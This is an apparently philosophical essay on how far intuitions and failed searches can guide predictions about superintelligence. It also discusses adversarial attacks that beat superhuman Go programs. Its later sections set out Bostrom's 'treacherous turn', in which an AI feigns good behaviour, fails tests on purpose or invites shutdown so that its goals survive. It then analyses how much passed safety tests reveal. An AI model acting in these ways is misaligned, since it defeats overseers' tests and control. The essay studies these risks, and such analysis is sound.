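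In the 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Edouard Machery objects to the cases philosophers use, which tend to be unusual and often separate features that go together in ordinary life. Killing an innocent person, for instance, usually involves malice and makes things worse overall, but in the transplant case it does neither. We learned to judge killings in which these features occurred together, so we have had little practice at judging killings in which they don't. Superintelligence is an extreme example. Every brilliant person we have met also got bored and wanted other people's respect, but the sand-counting machine is brilliant and does neither. If Machery is right, we should often be mistaken about such cases, and Weinberg's argument implies that nobody will notice the mistakes.

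### An experiment on professional philosophers

Philosophers have often replied that experts are less prone to these mistakes than the public. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. (Eric Schwitzgebel is also one of the two philosophers behind the idea of strange intelligence.)

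One scenario described a disease that would kill 800 people unless somebody acted. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so Program A was described as leaving 600 people to die. Another scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way. In the first such scenario they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

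Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, the two groups of philosophers should have been about equally inclined to take risks. The 47-percentage-point gap therefore means that at least roughly half of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

The order of the questions mattered too. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one case, someone could flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a person into its path or dropping the person through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as morally equivalent if they saw the switch case first, and 56% if they saw it second. The shift for the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but this comparison included only 99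 specialists, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce these effects by telling half the participants to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects, or already had a stable opinion on the boxcar cases, were also just as affected. In an earlier experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that the order of cases also influenced which general moral principle philosophers endorsed afterwards, but they did not find that effect in this experiment.

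Participants could reasonably have preferred the safe program when told that "200 people will be saved" if they read this as "at least 200". But the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario, where the answers moved towards an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also argue that experts who knew about these puzzles would probably have understood that the numbers were exact.

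A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), found a similar overall pattern when it tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Wording affected both groups, and its effect on the philosophers was somewhat smaller, but not significantly so. The philosophers seemed to have an advantage in one scenario, in which a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. Describing this as saving the five or as killing the one made a significant difference only to the laypeople. Wiegmann has since said that this result would not survive a correction for multiple tests, though he would bet on it replicating. Horvath and Wiegmann add that only an experiment could have shown where the philosophers would do better.

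The researchers in these experiments chose scenarios where earlier work had already found unstable intuitions, so their results don't show that most philosophical intuitions are unstable. Order also affected some boxcar cases much more than others. On Schwitzgebel and Cushman's seven-point scale of moral badness, the average rating of flipping the switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when the case came second, while the rating of pushing someone fell only from 5.5 to 5.2.

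Researchers could test intuitions about superintelligence in the same way, by asking some participants whether it would "resist being killed" and others whether it would "prevent a shutdown". If the two groups answered differently, their intuitions would be poor evidence about the machine. Even if they agreed, they could still be wrong, because people can make the same mistake under every wording.

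### Replies to the challenge

Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that intuition is part of our ordinary ability to make judgments, not a special faculty that we could do without. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and so forms a true belief about the time. Most people judge that she doesn't know the time, and they use the same ability to judge whether a real colleague knows when a meeting starts. Someone who rejected all such judgments would have to give up much everyday knowledge as well as philosophy.

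Other philosophers hold that an intuition is a distinct conscious state, partly because it can persist after the belief is gone, just as two equal lines in a well-known optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson finds no such state in himself, only an inclination to believe. His main point doesn't seem to depend on who is right about this. It is a good reply to anyone who wants to discard all intuitions, but it doesn't protect intuitions about superintelligence, because we have specific reasons to doubt those and can do so without doubting every intuition.

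Irikefe argues that Cummins demands too much, since eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist checks a patient's vision with a chart, but the specialist has to see the chart too. Anyone who checked the specialist's vision also relied on sight, and so on back to someone whose eyes nobody checked. We could check sight against touch or hearing instead, but those need calibrating as well. We still know a lot by looking, so Cummins's test can't be the right standard.

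One might object that daily life constantly tests eyesight in other ways, because people who misjudge a doorway walk into the frame. Irikefe answers that confidence in these checks also presupposes that perception is broadly reliable. That may be true, but we can see when a prediction about a doorway is wrong, and we can't yet do this for predictions about a superintelligence.

Cummins's dilemma also leaves out the usual way of calibrating an instrument, which is to test it where we know the answers and then use it where we don't. Weinberg and several colleagues proposed in 2012 that philosophers could calibrate intuitions by this kind of extrapolation, though they doubted that any method then available would achieve much. Irikefe is more optimistic. Galileo's telescope is an example of such extrapolation. As Machery points out, people had checked it against towers on earth but not against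 anything on the moon, and opponents such as Martin Horky used that gap to dismiss Galileo's reports. We need a further reason, such as an understanding of how lenses work, to be confident that an instrument performs as well on a new target.

For superintelligence, the nearest equivalent of the towers is existing AI. So far, the general public has done poorly at predicting a chatbot's choices, because their predictions stayed much too close to what people themselves would choose. We also have no theory as good as optics for judging how far skill at predicting chatbots would carry over to superintelligence. Still, someone who had usually been right about how new and unfamiliar systems would behave would deserve more trust than someone who had never tried to predict it.

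*Some hope for intuitions* (2010), a reply to Weinberg, argues that a source can provide evidence even if we can't detect its errors. The auction example supports this, since the expert's feeling has a likelihood ratio of 4 whether or not anyone learns which paintings she got wrong. The reply adds that intuitions come close to meeting Weinberg's standard if they are reliable, so the real dispute is whether they are. This seems right, but anyone using the expert's feeling needs a reason to think its ratio is near 4, and they would usually get one by checking for errors. Weinberg's standard is too strict as a definition of evidence, but it is reasonable advice about how much weight to give an untested source.

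Nevin Climenhaga argues in *Intuitions Are Used as Evidence in Philosophy* (2018) that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, though some philosophers have denied that their colleagues rely on intuitions at all. Philosophers tend to believe what they find intuitive, and they reject a theory more confidently when several quite different cases count against it. They also try to explain away intuitions that conflict with their own theories, which would be pointless if intuitions had no weight. Philosophers could be mistaken to treat intuitions as evidence, but explaining an intuition away is sensible, because it amounts to arguing that people would have the intuition even if it were false. For example, people would probably find a sand-counting superintelligence absurd whether or not one could exist, because the only highly intelligent beings they have known were human. If that is right,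 the likelihood ratio of their intuition is close to 1, so it is weak evidence.

### Evolutionary debunking

A debunking argument explains an intuition by a cause that has no connection with its truth. Evolutionary versions take this cause to be natural selection. People easily learn to fear snakes, and much less easily learn to fear electrical sockets, because snakes killed our ancestors and sockets did not. For superintelligence, the argument would go like this:

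1. Natural selection shaped our intuitions about other minds.
2. It did so by favouring people who predicted the humans and animals around them well.
3. No ancestor ever gained or lost anything by being right about a superintelligence.
4. We would therefore have the same intuitions about superintelligence whether they were true or false.

If the argument works, it lowers the intuition's likelihood ratio to 1, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be merciful, and then learns that this feeling comes from a long history of living among humans, has lost a reason to expect mercy, but that loss is not evidence of cruelty.

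The last step is the weak one, because a faculty that evolved for one task may still work on another. Mathematics is the clearest example. Being able to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers did not help any of our ancestors have more children, but people can prove it with abilities that presumably evolved for other purposes, such as keeping track of quantities, using language and following the consequences of a supposition. If the argument worked for every belief that had no effect on our ancestors' survival, it would also discredit most of mathematics and physics.

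The mathematical example also shows why intuitions need checking. By the standard mathematicians use for infinite collections, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair every whole number with its double, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on, and no number of either kind is left over. Yet it seems obvious that there are fewer even numbers, since they are only some of the whole numbers. That reasoning works for finite collections but fails for infinite ones. Mathematicians discovered the mistake because they had proofs to check their intuitions against, and people thinking about superintelligence have far fewer ways to correct theirs.

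To debunk a particular intuition, we therefore have to examine what it depends on. We expect a person who wants something to remove obstacles and keep useful tools. That expectation may carry over to a superintelligence, because it depends on how means relate to ends, and Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims supports a similar conclusion without relying on the intuition. We also expect an agent to get bored after years of the same task, but that expectation depends on something about human brains that a machine might not share. Both expectations come from the same evolutionary history, but the second is much weaker evidence about a machine.

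### Predictions and values

"A superintelligence would never spend its existence counting sand" can express either of two intuitions, a prediction about what the machine would do or a judgment that counting sand would waste such a mind. People can easily infer the prediction from the judgment, but a superintelligence could do something worthless even if it fully understood why humans consider it worthless.

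We could in principle measure how reliable a predictive intuition is. If people have a feeling about whether a machine would spend its time counting sand, the machine will either do so or not, and we could work out how often such feelings turn out to be right. It is much less clear what would make an intuition about value reliable. Suppose someone feels that it would be wrong to create a suffering mind to do our chores. Objecting that they have no track record with suffering machines would be odd, because they aren't forecasting anything.

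Reliability is a clearer standard for predictions than for moral intuitions, because whether a moral intuition can be reliable depends partly on what moral judgments are. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, an intuition could be right or wrong about them, and we could fairly ask why our feelings should match them. But we have no agreed way to check. If moral judgments instead express a person's own commitments, there may be nothing beyond those commitments for an intuition to get right.

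Some intuitions about value also contain a prediction. A person who opposes giving legal rights to machines may mean that they would still oppose it after years of thought, or after living alongside such machines. This prediction about their own mind could be wrong, like any other prediction.

Evidence of bias matters even to people who think intuitions reveal only what they are committed to. A commenter on Horvath and Wiegmann's study suggested that thought experiments are useful for revealing commitments, and Horvath replied that a biased answer may hide a commitment as easily as it hides a fact. The philosophers who would have taken the gamble under one wording and refused it under the other can't have been reporting a settled view about risking lives. Someone who wants to know what they think about the treatment of machines should at least describe the case in more than one way before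 answering.

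## Concluding that something cannot happen because no one can see how

People who say that a superintelligence could never do something are often relying on more than intuition. They have tried to think of a way it could and have not found one. For example, someone might spend an hour trying to work out how a program on a single computer in a locked room could get money, think of nothing, and conclude that it could not. How good this argument is depends on how likely that person was to find a way if one existed.

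In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine describe a doctor who makes the same kind of inference. He drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses, and gets ready to use it. His patient should object, because viruses are too small to see and the needle would look the same with or without them. If the worry had been mud, a careful look would have been enough. Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only to the extent that you would have seen it if it were.

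Suppose a lost ring is equally likely to be in a certain room or somewhere else, and nobody mistakes another object for it. If the room is nearly empty and the ring is there, a search finds it 90% of the time. In 100 cases, the ring is in the room 50 times and the searcher finds it 45 times. The other 55 searches fail, and the ring is in the room in only five of them, so a failed search lowers the probability that it is there from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the room is a crowded attic, where a search finds the ring only 10% of the time when it is there. Then 95 of the 100 searches fail, and the ring is in the attic in 45 of them, so a failed search lowers the probability only to about 47%.

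In general, if *p* is the prior probability and *d* is the chance that the search would have succeeded:

probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The likelihood ratio of a failed search is therefore 1 − d, or 0.1 for the empty room and 0.9 for the attic.

If many people have looked for a way something could happen and found none, their failure can be much stronger evidence than one person's. Suppose ten people search the attic, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the ring if it is there. They will all miss it about 35% of the time, so their failure lowers the probability that it is there from 50% to 26%. But if all ten look only in the boxes by the door, the last nine searches add no evidence.

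Somebody also has to have looked, as with the milk in the fridge, and even a careful search can provide no evidence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of searching for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If you share the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up the tracks, finding none is not evidence that no bear has visited.

### Wykstra's condition and the Bayesian account

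Stephen Wykstra stated a version of this rule in 1984, in a debate about God and evil. William Rowe had described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. Rowe could think of no good that would justify God in permitting this, so he inferred that there probably was none, which would mean that no traditional God exists. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the name to a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

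Wykstra's condition allows us to claim that something appears to be so only if we can reasonably believe that we would probably have noticed a difference if it were not. He argued that Rowe's claim failed this test because God could easily have reasons that humans would not recognise. Rowe did not contest the condition but thought his argument met it. One reason for thinking so is that a loving God would tell us the reasons for such suffering, or at least comfort us. They therefore disagreed about how likely we would be to know God's reasons if he had any.

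Justin McBrayer objected in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) that the condition would rule out a lot of good evidence. Suppose you put a tray of ice in the freezer an hour ago and conclude that it is still frozen. If the freezer had broken down and the ice had melted, you would have the same evidence, your memory of putting it there. Wykstra and Perrine reply that the condition is about conditional probability, not about what would have happened in the most similar alternative situation. On that reading, the ice example is not a counterexample, because most melted ice was not in a freezer.

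The condition applies only to evidence strong enough to take someone from undecided to nearly certain, which Wykstra and Perrine illustrate as a move from 50% to 99%. In *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, Perrine requires that the evidence be less than 50% likely if the conclusion were false. A failed search meets this requirement if it would have succeeded more than half the time were the object there. The requirement is necessary but far from sufficient. In the ring example, failing a search that would succeed half the time still leaves a probability of about 33% that the ring is there, and the search would have to succeed about 99% of the time to bring that down to 1%.

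In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn applied the same probabilistic reasoning to arguments from ignorance in general. Logic textbooks have long listed these arguments as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn hold that the textbook examples are merely weak. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has the same form whether the drug has been through fifty large trials or none. Its strength depends on the prior probability that the drug is toxic, how often the tests detect toxicity when it is present, and how often they correctly clear a safe drug.

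People seem to consider the reliability of a source when they judge negative evidence. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 people to read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a listener should be. Evidence from more reliable sources averaged 5.6, against 3.2 for less reliable ones such as interviews with passers-by. Arguments that something was not the case did only slightly worse than arguments that it was (4.3 against 4.5). But these participants could see where the evidence came from, while someone trying to imagine what a superintelligence could do has to judge the quality of their own search, which is harder.

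### Plans that people would not find

People are unlikely to find the best plans of an agent more capable than they are. The article *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Similarly, people who could usually find a superintelligence's best plans would be about as good at planning as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is more capable.

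But any plan that works is enough to show that something is possible, even if it isn't the best plan. A superintelligence could use either a stolen password or a method that no human would think of. Suppose 100 companies hire experts to look for ways to break into their computer systems. Forty of the companies have a weakness that an ordinary criminal could use, 30 have only weaknesses that no human would find, and 30 have none. If the experts find 90% of the ordinary weaknesses and none of the others, they will find nothing at 64 companies. An ordinary criminal could break into four of those 64, or about 6%, but a superintelligence that can use both kinds of weakness could break into 34, or about 53%.

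Before the review, the figures were 40% for the criminal and 70% for the superintelligence. So the failed search is some evidence that a superintelligence could not break in, but much stronger evidence that the criminal could not. The 53% also depends on the assumption that 30 of the companies have only hidden weaknesses. In real cases nobody knows that number, and people who disagree about what a superintelligence could do often disagree about a similar number.

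A plan that people fail to find may still be easy for them to follow once they see it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played an unexpected move, Move 37, in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising actions by AI systems, reports that human players have since improved by learning from such programs and giving up some of their traditional strategies. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even an AI less competent than a human could be unpredictable, because it searches among options that humans have difficulty handling.

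In some cases we can be confident that we would have found a way if there was one. A careful adult can check every possible line of play in noughts and crosses, so we know that even a superintelligence could not beat them. Physics can also rule out many possibilities at once. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes how physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test in 1945 considered whether it could set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen, and calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski says they could trust this result because the laws governing nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. We have no comparable laws for how a program might persuade a guard to open a door.

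### Predicting the result without the moves

We can sometimes predict what a more capable agent will achieve even though we can't predict how. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn the friend will make, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To do this, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know the route, or even where in the city they started.

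*Vingean uncertainty* has a chess example that shows why the two kinds of prediction come apart. Suppose you give a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make next, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move. But you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because Deep Blue makes a surprising move when it has calculated that the move is good, while RandomBlue makes one by chance. (Whether an agent's superiority also lets us dismiss behaviour that looks like a mistake is a separate question.)

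Chess ratings let us put a number on such predictions. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the expected score of a player who is rated *D* points above their opponent is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win scores one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A gap of 400 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games with an 800-point gap, the stronger player should score about 99 points. Someone who has never played chess can work this out, and the weaker player can't refute it by saying they don't see how they would lose.

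The formula is useful because chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and a long record of results from which to calculate ratings. We have no record of contests between a superintelligence and human institutions, so we have no rating gap to put into the formula. A superintelligence might also start at a disadvantage, without money, legal rights or control of any machinery, and even a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would win anyway has to argue that its advantage in ability is large enough to make up for what it lacks.

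### Limits on any agent

Intelligence also can't remove every obstacle. One limit is chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the outcome. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the bumper. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely lets you predict only one more bounce.

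AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's article, adds that one can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic process. For example, a casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can predict its profits for the year quite well. An agent may also be able to avoid the chaos. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims again instead of trying to predict 12 bounces.

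Lack of information and lack of time also limit what an agent can do. However intelligent it is, an agent can't work out the top card of a well-shuffled pack without evidence about the order. An agent that tried to read an encrypted message by testing every possible 128-bit key, at a trillion keys a second, would need about ten billion billion years. But an argument that something is impossible has to cover every way of doing it, and this calculation covers only one. The agent might instead find a flaw in the encryption or trick somebody into revealing the key.

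Cegłowski gives examples of a more intelligent side failing to get what it wants. Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus, and the birds defeated them by scattering. These are good counterexamples to the claim that the more intelligent side always wins, but they don't show that the less intelligent side is safe. People get cats into carriers every day, and humans have driven many species to extinction, often without intending to.

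### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Around 2023, the best Go programs, which were far stronger than any professional, turned out to have a weakness that people could use to beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a single move could take over an hour on a good home computer.

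The attacker won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people then used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

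The attacking program was poor at ordinary Go and lost even to amateurs. A rating based on those games would have predicted that it would lose almost every game to KataGo. The Elo formula puts every player on a single scale, so it can't describe a case where amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

Before this, people had good reason to think that no human could beat KataGo at full strength. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. But those players were mostly trying to play good Go, which seldom leads to the positions in which KataGo fails, so their thousands of ordinary games were a poor search for this kind of weakness.

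Later work found that the weakness was hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The updated versions resisted the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched very deeply.
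- The researchers alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final defender, then beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth.
- They built a professional-level Go program with a different type of neural network. It was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The defences helped against attacks the programs had already encountered, and deeper search made most attacks less successful. But the programs did not learn a general lesson about rings of stones, though human beginners learn it easily.

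These results are good evidence that a system can be far better than humans on average and still have a weakness that a human can exploit. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the researchers could practise as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that learned nothing from its defeats, and a superintelligence might notice what they were doing. The limited choice of moves in Go makes it unusually favourable for building a robust program, so the failure of the defences is more surprising.

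### Expecting something because no one has ruled it out

People also make the opposite mistake, expecting a superintelligence to be able to do something because no one has shown that it couldn't. For example, they may argue that it would escape any confinement because nobody has proved that some form of confinement would hold. Hahn and colleagues discuss a textbook argument with the same structure: "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." As with other failed searches, the lack of a disproof supports a claim only to the extent that someone would have found one if the claim were false.

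Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and are told that he hasn't said he isn't. You can be confident that he is coming if everyone has replied, but you have learned nothing if nobody has. In a second experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students rated such arguments on four topics. The average rating was 3.4 out of 10, but it was 6.2 when the argument was that a library book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say otherwise.

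Suppose that we give a claimed ability a 20% prior probability of being possible, and that if it were impossible, there would be a 90% chance that someone would have proved it by now. The lack of a proof then raises the probability that it is possible to about 71%. If the chance of a proof were 10%, the probability would rise only to about 22%.

Some impossibilities are easier to prove than others. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its parts, because the conservation of energy rules out every design. If they looked at a proposed power source and found no such objection, that would be some evidence that it could work. But nobody knows of a law that would settle whether a superintelligence could persuade any guard to release it. If it could not, we would probably still have no proof, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that it could.

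In debates like this, each side often accuses the other of shifting the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues argue that this accusation labels an argument as weak without explaining why. The argument about ghosts is weak because our tests for ghosts are poor and ghosts were improbable to begin with. For many claims about superintelligence, we would be unlikely to find either a method that works or a proof that none exists. Failing to find them therefore barely changes the probability, and a better estimate has to come from other evidence, such as what existing AI systems have managed to do in similar situations.

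## Using a mind's superiority to set evidence aside

A novice who sees a grandmaster give up a queen usually assumes there was a good reason, because the grandmaster understands the game so much better. People argue the same way about superintelligence, treating its superiority as a reason to set aside what they can see. They say that if it does something that looks foolish, it probably knows something we don't, and that if it does something that looks kind, it may be planning further ahead than we can follow.

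Deferring to a superior player often works with chess programs. A club player might watch a top program make 1,000 moves, ten of which are mistakes. Eight of the mistakes might look wrong to her, but so might 99 of the 990 good moves. Only eight of the 107 moves that look wrong would then be mistakes, or about 7%, so she should usually trust the program over her own judgment. But the same deference would have been misleading in the games that the Go program KataGo lost by forming a ring of stones, where someone who knew the trick could judge the position better than the program did.

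This kind of deference also applies only to skill. A strange move by a strong program is probably good for the program and therefore bad for its opponent. If a superintelligence did something that seemed to harm people, its intelligence would be a reason to think the act served its own goals, but not that it served ours.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Sceptical theists can go further, because they start from the belief that God is perfectly good. They hold that when humans can't see a reason God might have for permitting an evil, this is little evidence that there is none. Wykstra's reply to Rowe is one version of this view. In another, the philosopher Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know about are representative of all the goods and evils there are. The fawn's suffering might therefore serve some good that no one has thought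 of.

John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) argues that Bostrom makes the same move in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom worries because the first superintelligence could gain the power to shape the future, could have almost any goal, and would probably want resources that humans need. Critics suggest that developers could keep the AI in a closed, simulated environment, watch how it treats people there, and release it only after it has behaved well many times.

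Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI could realize that it benefits from behaving well until people can no longer stop it. The "treacherous turn" is his term for the moment when it stops pretending. People deceive each other this way too. In Danaher's example, an academic pretends to have no interest in a colleague's research, wins the colleague's trust, and then publishes the ideas as his own. An AI might also fail hard tests on purpose so that its progress doesn't alarm anyone. It might even behave badly enough for its programmers to shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

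The two arguments have the same structure. Rowe infers that an evil is pointless because it seems pointless, and Bostrom's critics infer that an AI is benign because it seems benign. The reply to both is that a mind far above ours could have purposes we can't infer from what we observe. Danaher doubts that any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, though he allows that some amount might. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warns against interpreting it too narrowly.

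Danaher concedes three differences between the two cases. God is supposed to have unlimited power and intelligence, while a superintelligence would only have much more of both than we do. God is also supposed to have created everything, so everything in the world is some evidence of his character, which is not true of an AI. And sceptical theists explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

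Danaher thinks the similarities hold despite these differences, but the limits on a superintelligence matter for testing because a mind with limits can make mistakes, including in keeping up a pretence. Developers can also copy an AI, alter the copy and see what changes, which nobody can do with God.

### What sceptical theism may cost

Critics of sceptical theism say that doubt about God's reasons can't be confined to the problem of evil. Danaher describes a person who finds a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death. Almost anyone would say the person should untie the child and call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist who thinks suffering may serve some unknown good has to consider that a rescue might prevent that good. If they can't tell whether it would, they seem to have no basis for deciding what to do, a problem philosophers call moral paralysis.

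One might answer that a doctor treats a bleeding patient despite possible unknown side effects, because they don't cancel the known benefit. But the theist also believes, as the doctor need not, that someone perfectly good could stop the bleeding and is letting it continue for a reason.

The doubt may also spread to other religious beliefs. Arguments for God's existence usually assume something about what God would do, such as create an orderly world. The philosopher Rob Lovering argues that sceptical theists can't consistently make such assumptions. Erik Wielenberg argues that they can't rule out that God is lying to them, since God could have a reason unknown to them for lying too. Defenders of sceptical theism deny that it has these consequences, and Danaher takes no side.

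Doubts about AI would not spread as far, because believing that superintelligence is possible doesn't affect how we understand everything else. But Danaher argues that they could still spread to every AI we use, because if a system can hide its abilities, a dangerous one may already exist. By this reasoning, he suggests, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might have been biding its time. Bostrom does allow that there may be a brief moment when an AI has first thought of deceiving people and has not yet hidden the thought, but nobody was looking for that moment in Watson.

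### Absurdity or greater alarm

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the treacherous turn commits Bostrom to absurd beliefs, so he should revise or abandon it. Engineers constantly infer from a technology's past performance that it is safe to use, and so far this has worked reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom's position to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has always risen before. Hume may have been right, but we all sensibly ignore his argument in daily life. On this view, AI could still be dangerous, but people should go on testing it cautiously and not reject the results because of a far-fetched possibility.

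The other conclusion is that Bostrom should be more alarmed than he is. If we can't tell what a superintelligence would do, or trust how it behaves in tests, we should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has deceived us. The benefits of AI would not be a reason to continue, because something that helps us now could be part of a plan that harms us later. Danaher thinks this conclusion may have an advantage over the charge of absurdity, because testers see an AI only in an artificial environment, while a believer can look for God's intentions in the whole of creation.

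He does not choose between the two. His main point is that people in this debate need to decide how probable a scenario must be before it counts.

The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of the case for absurdity. Hume's doubt applies to everything equally, but Bostrom gives a specific reason why good behaviour in a test might not continue. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test, just as a restaurant may well clean its kitchen before an inspection it knows about. We can ignore Hume's doubt and still have reason to prefer tests that the agent doesn't know about.

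The case for greater alarm is also overstated. If Watson's good behaviour were no evidence either way, we would keep the probability we gave to its being a hidden superintelligence before we saw it behave. That probability was tiny, because we know roughly how its engineers built it and what such programs can do.

### What a passed test is worth

In both conclusions, Danaher treats the evidence from a test as something we must either accept or throw away. Likelihood ratios allow for cases in between. Suppose a developer runs a safety test on 1,000 AI systems, half of them benign and half deceptive, and the benign systems pass 99% of the time. How strongly a pass indicates that a system is benign then depends on how often the deceptive ones pass.

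| | Deceptive systems pass 95% of the time | Deceptive systems pass 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Benign systems that pass | 495 | 495 |
| Deceptive systems that pass | 475 | 150 |
| Chance that a system that passes is deceptive | 49% | 23% |
| Chance that a system that fails is deceptive | 83% | 99% |

If benign systems pass a test 99% of the time and a system starts with a 50% chance of being deceptive, the effect of a pass depends on how often deceptive systems pass. If they pass 95% of the time, a pass favours "benign" by a ratio of 99 to 95, or 1.04, and the chance of deception falls only to 49%. If they pass 30% of the time, the ratio is 3.3 and the chance falls to 23%. So Bostrom needs to show that a deceptive system would pass nearly as often as a benign one, not that tests are worthless in principle.

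A system's superiority helps to show that it would pass tests as often as a benign system even if it were deceptive, but is not enough on its own. To pass that often, a deceptive system has to know what testers consider good behaviour, care enough about what happens after the test to keep up the act, and avoid slips. It doesn't always have to recognise a test, because a cautious system could behave well whenever it was unsure of getting away with anything else. Greater intelligence makes most of this easier, but researchers can investigate how easy it is for a particular system.

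The table also shows that a test can be nearly useless when a system passes it and very useful when the system fails. In the left-hand column, a failure raises the chance of deception from 50% to 83%. Someone can therefore consistently be unimpressed by good behaviour and worried by bad behaviour, but they can't consistently count both as evidence of deception. If bad behaviour makes deception more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

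Passing a test could in theory be slight evidence of deception, if deceptive systems tried so hard that they passed 99.9% of the time while benign ones failed more often through carelessness. But a failure would then have to be evidence that the system is benign. Someone who finds an AI's perfect record suspicious should therefore accept that a few failures would have reassured them.

### Repeating the test

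Repeating a very weak test enough times can sometimes make it a strong one. If a deceptive system has a 5% chance of failing each time, a benign one has a 1% chance, and the runs are independent, then ten passes in a row lower the chance of deception from 50% to about 40%, and a hundred lower it to less than 2%.

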